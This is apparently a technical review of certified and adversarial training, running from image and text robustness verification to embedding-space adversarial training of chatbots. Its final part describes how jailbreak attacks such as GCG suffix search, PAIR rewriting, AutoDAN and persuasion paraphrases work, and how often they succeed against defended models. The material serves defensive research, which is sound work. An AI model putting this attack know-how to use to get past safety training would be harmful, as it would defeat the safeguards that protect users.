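Any of these combined losses can be lower than the worst-case loss. In the example, suppose PGD stopped too early and returned x = 0, where the loss is 0.598. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss would be 0.600, below the worst-case loss of 0.644. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, but the verifier's certificate is valid whatever loss the network was trained with.

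Researchers have disagreed about whether the training loss should be close to the true worst-case loss. Mao and colleagues designed TAPS on the assumption that it should, and on a small network its average error was about five times smaller than SABR's. De Palma and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by varying α and comparing each training loss with a tighter bound from branch-and-bound. The best networks came from losses that were above this bound at radius 2 and below it at radius 8, so it seems that a loss can train a network well even when it estimates the worst case poorly. The result at radius 8 is less certain, because the branch-and-bound value is itself an upper bound on the worst-case loss and was computed for only 100 images.

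The choice of verifier matters much more for these networks than for those trained on IBP alone. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) ran verifiers of increasing strength on the same CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2. For the MTL-IBP network, IBP certified 0.62% of the test images, a tighter method based on linear bounds certified 23.31%, and branch-and-bound certified 64.41%. For the IBP-trained network, the figures were 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%. MTL-IBP produced the better network, but checking it only with the bounds used in its training would have suggested that it had almost no certified robustness.

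Verifying the MTL-IBP network on 10,000 images took about 75 hours on one graphics processor, while training it took about 10. To save time, Melis and colleagues first discard images that the network misclassifies or for which AutoAttack finds an adversarial example. They then try IBP, CROWN (a linear-bound method like DeepPoly) and α-CROWN in turn, and run branch-and-bound only if all three fail to certify the image. They stop after 1,000 seconds per image and count anything unresolved as uncertified.

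### A controlled comparison

Published results for certified training were hard to compare because papers used different verifiers and time limits, and often copied scores for older methods without retuning those methods. CTBench implemented the methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code normalized data inside the network, and tuned every method. The table gives clean accuracy (on unaltered images), then certified accuracy, for CNN7.

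| Training | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 2 | CIFAR-10, radius 8 | TinyImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.43% / ≈0 | 88.67% / ≈0 | 78.71% / ≈0 | 46.78% / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.54% / 93.80% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 98.66% / 93.68% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 98.56% / 93.95% | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
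| MTL-IBP | 98.74% / 93.90% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

The "≈0" entries are rough estimates because the researchers stopped after the first ten images, none of which the verifier could verify within 1,000 seconds.

Adding PGD to IBP clearly helps at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2, MTL-IBP beat IBP by about 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At radius 8, it was still almost 6 points ahead in clean accuracy, but the difference in certified accuracy was negligible. Over three training runs, IBP averaged 34.99% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. Proper tuning also narrowed the gap in certified accuracy on MNIST. The best of the newer methods led IBP by 0.52 points in the earlier literature and by 0.15 points in CTBench.

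These networks also leave far fewer images undecided. At radius 2 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network was proven robust on 64.41% of the images and resisted the attacks on 67.69%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The PGD-trained network resisted the attacks on 72.41%. It may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove that, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 72.41%.

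Under attack at radius 8, SABR scored slightly higher than PGD training, 36.11% to 35.93%. This is probably because the PGD baseline was weak. Melis and colleagues found that shortening PGD training to 30 passes over the data raised its score to 42.55%.

All these scores may be slightly optimistic. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in this area commonly tune their settings on the same images they use for the final evaluation.

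The attacks used in training are short. CTBench used 1 to 10 PGD steps, with three restarts, and found that more than one step usually lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy. One likely reason is that these networks have few unstable ReLUs, so the loss changes smoothly and a single step finds a good direction. If M is the total number of attack steps, an MTL-IBP or SABR update takes about as much compute as M + 2 ordinary updates. An update with a 100-step attack would therefore take about 34 times as much compute as one with a one-step attack, and the results so far suggest no benefit.

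### Learning from a PGD-trained teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two papers from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is a PGD-trained network that stays fixed, and the student has the same CNN7 design but also trains on IBP bounds.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a student network to imitate the values in a teacher's last hidden layer. Training uses both PGD examples and IBP ranges for these values. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at radius 2, imitating the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At radius 8, clean accuracy rose by about a point, while certified accuracy did not change measurably.

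Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, changes only the PGD part of MTL-IBP's loss. Given the attacked image, the student is trained to match the probabilities the teacher gives for the unaltered image. This gives the difference between the student's class scores a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, the target difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

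The table again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues took the MTL-IBP figures from CTBench and the CC-Dist figures from De Palma's work.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2 | CIFAR-10, radius 8 | TinyImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

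CC-Dist has the best clean accuracy in all three settings and AD-CERT the best certified accuracy, but the certified gains over MTL-IBP are less than one point. When Melis and colleagues reran both distillation methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist at radius 2 grew to 5.40 points. Tuning probably explains much of this larger gap, because they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist scored almost 5 points lower than in De Palma's own experiments.

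It is also unclear how much the teacher's robustness contributes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.85% with a PGD-trained teacher and 35.37% with a normally trained one. Some of the benefit may come from learning probabilities instead of hard labels.

Even with a teacher, training for certification still lowers accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8, the AD-CERT student's clean accuracy was almost 20 points below its teacher's. SortNet, a different kind of network that limits by design how fast its outputs can change, does better in this setting, with a certified accuracy of 40.39%. At smaller radii, it falls behind the methods that combine PGD and IBP.

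Certified scores are much lower still on harder images. On the downscaled version of ImageNet, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by only 1 step out of 255.

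## Certified training of text models: synonyms, typos and edits

In certified training for images, the attacker can change each pixel by any amount within a small range, so the possible inputs form a box. A text attacker instead chooses from a discrete list of words or characters. To use IBP on text, researchers replace this list with a region of embedding space that contains the embedding of every item, then bound the model's output over the whole region.

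### From a list of words to a region

Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, and an attacker may replace "good" (0.6, 0.2) with "great" (0.8, 0.3) or "nice" (0.5, 0.5). The smallest box around these three points spans 0.5 to 0.8 in the first number and 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Jia and colleagues build one such box for each position in the sentence, and IBP passes the boxes through the network as it does with ranges of pixel values.

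The convex hull is a tighter region that contains only weighted averages of the three vectors. Here it is a triangle with a word at each corner, and it fills 39% of the box. The rest of the box contains points such as (0.8, 0.5), whose first number comes from "great" and second from "nice". A bound over the box must also cover these points, so it can be looser than necessary. But boxes are much easier to pass through a network than triangles.

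A bound over either kind of region covers every combination of swaps. A sentence of 20 words with 5 options each has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion, but building the regions takes only 20 × 5 = 100 word vectors. Each version has every word's vector inside the region for that position, so if the margin stays above zero throughout the regions, no combination of swaps can change the answer.

In a model that adds up one score per word, the worst sentence takes the lowest-scoring option at each position, so we can find it by looking at 100 scores. A real network mixes the words in later layers, which is why it needs IBP.

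Another option is to give all interchangeable words the same vector, so that swaps have no effect and no bounds are needed. But a word's synonyms have synonyms of their own, so words with different meanings can end up sharing a vector. Jia and colleagues found that this would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model with grouped words classified 71.3% of film reviews correctly, with all of those answers robust by construction.

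### Synonym swaps in reviews and sentence pairs

In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained several small models on two tasks. In IMDB, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence in SNLI. Each word had at most eight allowed replacements.

Jia and colleagues trained with a combination of the ordinary loss and the loss computed from IBP's bound. They grew the boxes from zero to full size during training. Without this gradual growth, one model's certified accuracy was 5 points lower. Pretrained word vectors can place synonyms far apart, so Jia and colleagues also added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector, and drew the boxes around the transformed vectors. Without this layer, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2%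 on IMDB.

The table shows results for the convolutional network on IMDB and for a model that adds up word vectors on SNLI. The attack is a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered versions of a text and changes and combines them over 40 rounds.

| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
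| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Data augmentation here means adding four randomly altered copies of each training example. It worked fairly well on SNLI, where its best model kept 70.8% accuracy under attack. IBP certified only 1.4% accuracy for that model, but this is weak evidence that the model is fragile, because IBP's bounds are very loose for networks trained without IBP. For the IBP-trained networks, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by no more than about 2 points, and the true robust accuracy lies between them.

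Training on the bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certified score on IMDB is only about 3 points above the 71.3% that Dong and colleagues got by grouping words, although the two figures come from different papers. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

### Typos, and what an attack can miss

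Jia and colleagues let every word change at once. A person making typos changes only a few characters, and a set of boxes around all the characters would allow far too much. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a region that takes the number of changes into account:

1. Join the vectors of all the characters into one long vector x for the whole sentence.
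2. For each possible single typo, work out the change d that it makes to x.
3. To allow up to three typos, place a corner at x + 3d for each typo, and one at x itself.
4. Take the convex hull of all the corners.

A sentence with three typos has the vector x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃. This is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃, so it lies inside the hull. In the largest case from the film-review data, the hull has 206 corners and contains 1,436,026 sentences.

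Huang and colleagues pass each corner through the linear part of the first layer and record the lowest and highest value of each output. These bounds are exact for each output taken separately, because a linear function over a hull reaches its extremes at the corners. They use ordinary IBP from the second layer on.

They tested shallow convolutional networks on SST, which contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News, which contains news texts sorted by topic. A typo replaced a character with one from a neighboring key. Because the number of changes was small, they could also run the network on every allowed version of each sentence, which gives the true robust accuracy. Each cell in the table gives accuracy under attack, then true robust accuracy.

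| Training | SST, up to 3 typos | SST, up to 3 synonyms | AG News, up to 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% / 10.3% | 71.3% / 69.8% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| Data augmentation | 37.8% / 13.7% | 72.7% / 71.6% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 74.9% / 25.8% | 76.8% / 74.6% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| IBP | 73.1% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 76.5% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on SST to resist typos chosen by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to estimate which character swap would raise the loss most. When tested with HotFlip, the network had the highest score among the defenses, 74.9%, but its score fell to 25.8% when every possible version of each sentence was checked. It seems to have learned to resist HotFlip's choices in particular. In one example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" was enough to reverse the prediction on a short sentence. By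 comparison, a PGD-trained digit network lost less than one point when Tjeng and colleagues checked it with an exact solver.

The gap is much smaller for synonyms, where a sentence has at most 5,136 allowed versions and a search can easily find the ones the model gets wrong. IBP training also gave lower clean accuracy than adversarial training on SST with typos, 74.2% compared with 79.0%.

Checking every version of a sentence also proves robustness, but it became too slow beyond three typos on SST and two on AG News. IBP takes the same time regardless of how many typos are allowed. Its bounds are tighter when synonyms lie closer together, because the hull around them is smaller. When Huang and colleagues switched to word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart, the share of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2 percentage points.

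### Searching the right region without a proof

ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, uses gradients to search the convex hull of each word's candidates. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the candidates. For example, weights of 0.2 for "good", 0.7 for "great" and 0.1 for "nice" give the point (0.73, 0.30). The search takes ten gradient steps, adjusting the weights at every position to raise the loss. ASCC computes the weights with a softmax, which keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1, so it doesn't need the projection that PGD would need to stay inside the hull. The model then trains on the point the search found.

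The hull contains every allowed sentence, so a proof that the model is correct throughout the hull would be a certificate. ASCC doesn't provide one. It evaluates the model at a handful of points and, like PGD, may miss a worse one. Its search also balances high loss against a penalty that steers the weights toward a single real word at each position, which makes the training examples more realistic. Adding the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 61.6% to 75.7% under an attack called PWWS, which replaces words one by one in order of importance.

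ASCC was a better empirical defense than IBP training. On IMDB, with the same kind of network, its accuracy was 78.2% under the genetic attack and 76.2% under PWWS, compared with 75.0% and 69.5% for IBP training. Dong and colleagues also applied ASCC to BERT, a larger pretrained transformer, which raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. They report no certified accuracy for any of these models.

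The 69.5% for the IBP-trained network falls below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified, probably because the two figures refer to different perturbation sets. The certificate excludes swaps that make a sentence too implausible, but Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without that filter.

### Insertions and deletions

Inserting a character shifts every later character by one position and makes the text longer. IBP needs an input of fixed length, so none of the regions above can handle insertions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that uses no regions and instead limits how much the network's output can change per character edit.

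If one edit can change the margin m by at most G, k edits can lower it by at most kG. The certified radius is therefore m/G, rounded down. A text with a margin of 2.6 in a network with G = 1 has a certified radius of 2, because two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6 and a third could make it negative. Computing the radius takes one forward pass.

To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues work out a limit for each layer and multiply the limits:

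- **Embedding.** A replacement changes the sequence by at most the largest distance between two character vectors. An insertion or deletion changes it by at most the length of the longest vector.
- **Convolution.** Each character falls into several overlapping windows (ten of them for AG News), so the limit adds up the effect of the weights at every position in the window.
- **Output.** The limit is the distance between the weights of the two classes being compared.

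Between layers, they measure changes with a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, which can compare sequences of different lengths.

Ordinary training makes G very large. On SST-2, a version of the film-review task, one network reached 87.2% clean accuracy with G = 129, and LipsLev could not verify any of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its own limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% that a model gets by always giving the same answer.

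On AG News, their most accurate network classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. The table shows how it did against edits.

| Measure | 1 edit | 2 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Every version checked | 62.07% | Too slow |
| Verified by IBP | 29.10% | Not possible |
| Verified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

The IBP row uses an adapted method that runs the first part of the network on every edited text before computing ranges. For a single edit, checking every version is the better choice if time allows, because LipsLev's result is 23 points below the true robustness. But a text can have up to 85,686 single-edit versions, and two edits would give billions. Checking the single-edit versions took 29 seconds on average, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev.

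LipsLev did much better on a set of long news articles, where it verified 75.33% at two edits and 79.33% were still classified correctly under attack. That test covered only 50 articles. Longer texts were also easier to verify within AG News, probably because the network adds up evidence over all positions, so a long text can produce a large margin while the effect of one edit stays the same.

### Why transformers are harder

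LipsLev certifies networks with a single convolutional layer. Current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of attention. In attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adding up the products gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of information from all the tokens.

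The bounds are loose because attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. If both numbers equal the same x between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Each attention score sums many such products, so their errors accumulate.

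We lose further precision if we bound each softmax weight separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Softmax weights must sum to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The separate ranges would still allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

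Certification is still manageable with a single layer of attention. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of the answers from an attention model they trained on SNLI. Depth is the bigger problem, because each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the layer before and widens them again. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a toy four-layer transformer by checking whether small input changes could alter which token receives the most attention. Passing bounds through layer by layer certified 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth, although attacks failed to change the result in 95% and 80% of cases, respectively.

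Certification against edits faces two more obstacles. LipsLev needs a limit on how fast each layer's output can change with its input, and standard attention has no such limit over all possible inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also point to the tokenizer, since nobody has bounded how much a single edit can change the tokens.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Recent work on transformers mostly verifies models after ordinary training. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on the products in attention. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and at most k. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.1, while the true product is 0.09. A standard method from 2020 always uses the same one of these two bounds. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average of both and adjust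 the weights by gradient steps until the overall bound is good enough.

Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, on short film reviews and Yelp reviews. The attacker could shift the embedding of only one word. The new method made almost no difference with one layer, but with six it could certify shifts up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method. It was also slow, taking an average of 16 minutes per six-layer film-review case, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method. They acknowledge that the certified region around a word may contain few real words.

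Zhang and colleagues verified the outputs of GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and, on film-review inputs of 8 tokens, BERT-tiny (two layers, 4.4 million parameters). Every number in every token's embedding could change at once, each by up to a fixed radius. They checked whether BERT-tiny's classification stayed the same and whether GPT-2's most likely next token did. The table gives the share of inputs that passed verification, then the share that withstood random changes and PGD.

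| Radius | BERT-tiny | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% / 99% | 98% / 100% |
| 0.001 | 97% / 98% | 92% / 96% |
| 0.002 | 95% / 98% | 40% / 90% |

Their largest model was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, but they checked only the attention in its second layer. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified in 41.1% of cases that the token receiving the most attention would stay the same. Random changes and PGD failed to change which token that was in 90.9% of cases. Each input took about 45 minutes.

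For the outputs in the table, Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole network at once with a linear function around the original input, which avoids the build-up of errors from layer to layer. They add an allowance for the approximation error, which they estimate by sampling random changes and multiplying the largest error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, PGD changed the predicted tokens for two GPT-2 inputs that had passed verification. They raised the factor to 2 and found no more counterexamples.

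The paper describes its results as sound, but its allowance for error is estimated from samples rather than proven, and the safety factor is based on attacks that failed. The paper also gives a proven formula for the error. In its toy transformer, the formula gave values at least 75 times as large as the sampled ones, so using it on GPT-2 would probably leave very little certified.

The radii are also too small to cover swapping even one token. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so covering the smallest swap would take a radius about 15 times as large as the largest one in the table.

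## PGD adversarial training of large language models in embedding space

Chatbots have billions of parameters, far more than current verifiers can handle, so researchers train them with PGD and test them with attacks. The usual method is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which shifts the embeddings of a harmful prompt and trains the model to refuse anyway. CAT takes far less computation than training on adversarial text and makes many known jailbreaks much less successful. But it doesn't certify robustness, and often makes a model worse at answering ordinary requests.

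### Why searching over tokens is slow

An attacker who can append 20 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary to a prompt can choose from about 10^90 suffixes. PGD cannot search them directly because tokens are discrete.

The best-known suffix attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, runs the model on several hundred candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested models with 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 runs of the model for a single prompt.

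R2D2, an earlier training method, used GCG anyway but cut the search to five rounds per update. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAT and compared the computation the two methods require. For each harmful prompt, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, while CAT needs 10 of each. Over a full training run, R2D2 takes about 166 million passes and CAT takes 234,000, about 700 times fewer.

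The saving is smaller in practice, partly because a graphics processor can test many candidates at once. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Dékány and colleagues list 128 processor-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT.

### How CAT works

Each harmful training prompt x comes with a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." One update goes like this:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the prompt, and give each one a shift δᵢ that starts at zero.
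2. Use PGD to adjust the shifts so that the harmful reply becomes more likely. Shorten any shift whose length exceeds the radius ε.
3. After ten steps, compute the probabilities of both replies to the shifted prompt.
4. Update the model to make the safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely. In the same update, train it on ordinary requests with no shifts.

If E(x) is the sequence of embeddings, δ* the final set of shifts, and q an ordinary request with answer a, the loss is

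loss = −log p(y | E(x) + δ*) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ*) − log p(a | q).

The last term is the utility loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues give it twice the weight of each other term, and 7 of every 8 training examples are ordinary requests. They also limit the benefit of lowering the first two terms, because without a limit the model started to refuse harmless requests.

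PGD here searches for a shift that produces one particular harmful reply. Even if it found the best possible shift for that reply, a different shift might produce another harmful reply that training did not cover.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful prompts. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it lowered PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. An embedding attack with no limit on the length of its shifts broke every model they had trained.

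### Preference training, inner layers and paraphrases

Continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO), from the same paper, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p₀, which sees the prompt without shifts:

h = log [ p(y | E(x) + δ*) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | E(x) + δ*) / p₀(ŷ | x) ].

The number h measures how much more strongly the model prefers the safe reply to the harmful one than the original model did. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the target is h = 2, so the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful one's should be e² (about 7.4) times what it was in the original model. The loss also rises when h exceeds the target, which helps prevent blanket refusal.

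On Phi-3-mini, PAIR succeeded on 40% of prompts both before and after CAT, but on none after CAPO. CAPO's robustness comes from the embedding shifts. On Gemma-2B, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 points, while the same preference training without shifts lowered it by 2.5 points, which is one prompt out of 40.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD at four layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation's length at each layer. They reasoned that inner layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might remove unwanted behavior more thoroughly.

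Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a combination of latent adversarial training and embedding shifts. PAIR succeeded against this model 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training without attacks, and GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the inner layers from that of the embeddings. Some prompts that the researchers found by hand still jailbroke the model.

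MixAT addresses the weakness against rewritten prompts. In half of the training batches, it rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs PGD around the rewritten version. The perturbation set is therefore a collection of small balls, one around each paraphrase.

Dékány and colleagues test each prompt as a plain request and with six kinds of attack, and count it as broken if any of these succeeds. On Llama-3-8B, 90% of prompts were broken on the original model, 82.5% after CAT and 25% after MixAT. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 100%, 95% and 52.5%. One of the six attacks uses the same persuasion strategies as MixAT's training, which favors MixAT, but MixAT also did better than CAT against most of the others.

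These scores are noisy. Dékány and colleagues attacked the same CAT-trained model three times with different random choices, and the attacks succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of prompts.

### Giving more weight to the hardest prompts

WARDEN, introduced by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. It leaves the attack alone and changes how training combines the losses. Instead of the average loss over the harmful prompts in a batch, it uses

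T · log( average of e^(Lᵢ/T) ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on prompt i and T controls how strongly the hard prompts count. Suppose three prompts have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. Under an ordinary average, each gets 25% of the weight. With T = 10 the hard prompt gets 29%, and with T = 1 it gets 71%. WARDEN adjusts T during training, using a limit on how far the weights may move from equal. The limit is a KL divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two distributions differ.

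The method minimizes a "worst-case" loss, where the worst case is over ways of weighting the training prompts. This loss does not measure how the model performs on the worst input near any one prompt.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues averaged attack success rates over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN lowered the average from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. Without WARDEN, their CAPO model still complied with 67.5% of the plain requests, so CAPO's earlier success doesn't seem to carry over to every model.

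On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced CAT's attack success rate to zero in all four tests, but the share of simple harmless requests the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. The WARDEN paper acknowledges that giving known attacks extra weight does not guarantee robustness to very different ones.

### Ten steps instead of 100

The table lists each method's settings and training compute. The radii for CAT and CAPO are fractions of the average length of the model's embeddings.

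| Method | PGD steps | Radius | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 10 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 234,000 passes |
| CAPO | 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 552,960 passes |
| LAT with embedding shifts | | Chosen by search | 9 times the passes of refusal training without attacks |
| MixAT | 10 | 0.075 | 8 processor-hours (7 billion parameters) |
| WARDEN | Same as the method it modifies | Same as the method it modifies | Similar to the method it modifies |
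| ER-CAT | 10 | 0.05 | 8 to 18 minutes |

Xhonneux and colleagues give two radii for training Gemma and Phi-3 with CAT, 0.1 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix.

CAT and CAPO use 10 PGD steps rather than 100. Using 100 would be computationally feasible. By Xhonneux and colleagues' way of counting, it would multiply the number of passes by 8.5 for CAPO and by about 5.8 for CAT, where most of the batch consists of ordinary requests that PGD doesn't perturb. CAT would still need over 100 times fewer passes than R2D2.

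There is little sign that more steps would help. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO, GCG's success rate fell by 52.5 percentage points with ten steps and 62.5 with one. The one-step version lost slightly more accuracy on general-knowledge questions. The GCG test used only 40 prompts, so the two versions are probably about equally robust to it.

One variant of MixAT trains on some examples from a 100-step attack, but that attack is GCG, not PGD. Training this way raised the training time on one processor from about 2 hours to 16.

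### Six models against six attacks

Fu and Wang (2026) tested CAT alongside their own version, ER-CAT, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. ER-CAT adds a penalty on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The penalty is the sum of (σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is the average singular value, so it pulls the singular values closer together.

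For both methods, they used ten PGD steps of length 0.01, a radius of 0.05 and 60 updates. They then attacked each model with 100 harmful prompts, tried every finished jailbreak five times and averaged the results. GCG, BEAST, GCQ and AutoDAN add a 20-token suffix to the request, DeepInception wraps the request in a role-play, and PAIR rewrites the request.

The utility score is the percentage of ordinary questions on which another language model prefers the tested model's answer to that of an older reference model, adjusted for length. Each table cell gives the figure for the original model, then after CAT, then after ER-CAT. Lower attack figures and higher utility scores are better.

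| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 81.8 / 14.4 / 16.2 | 75.0 / 4.6 / 6.4 | 14.8 / 0.4 / 2.2 | 39.8 / 5.8 / 8.2 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.86 / 36.66 / 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 65.8 / 5.0 / 6.6 | 69.8 / 3.2 / 3.2 | 43.0 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 90.96 / 15.76 / 29.09 |
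| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 18.2 / 17.2 / 10.4 | 5.6 / 8.0 / 1.2 | 7.2 / 4.0 / 0.4 | 30.8 / 8.0 / 2.0 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.70 / 67.51 / 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 20.8 / 4.4 / 9.0 | 6.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 85.99 / 45.71 / 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 71.6 / 21.2 / 15.4 | 59.8 / 17.8 / 6.6 | 15.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 58.5 / 0.2 / 1.4 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.14 / 77.07 / 74.06 |
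| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 37.2 / 11.2 / 10.4 | 10.6 / 2.6 / 6.2 | 4.0 / 0.2 / 1.6 | 15.4 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 63.96 / 41.75 / 40.37 |

CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 cases. The exception is GCQ on Llama-2, where the rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. The biggest reductions often came with a large loss of utility. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the utility score dropped from 90.96 to 15.76.

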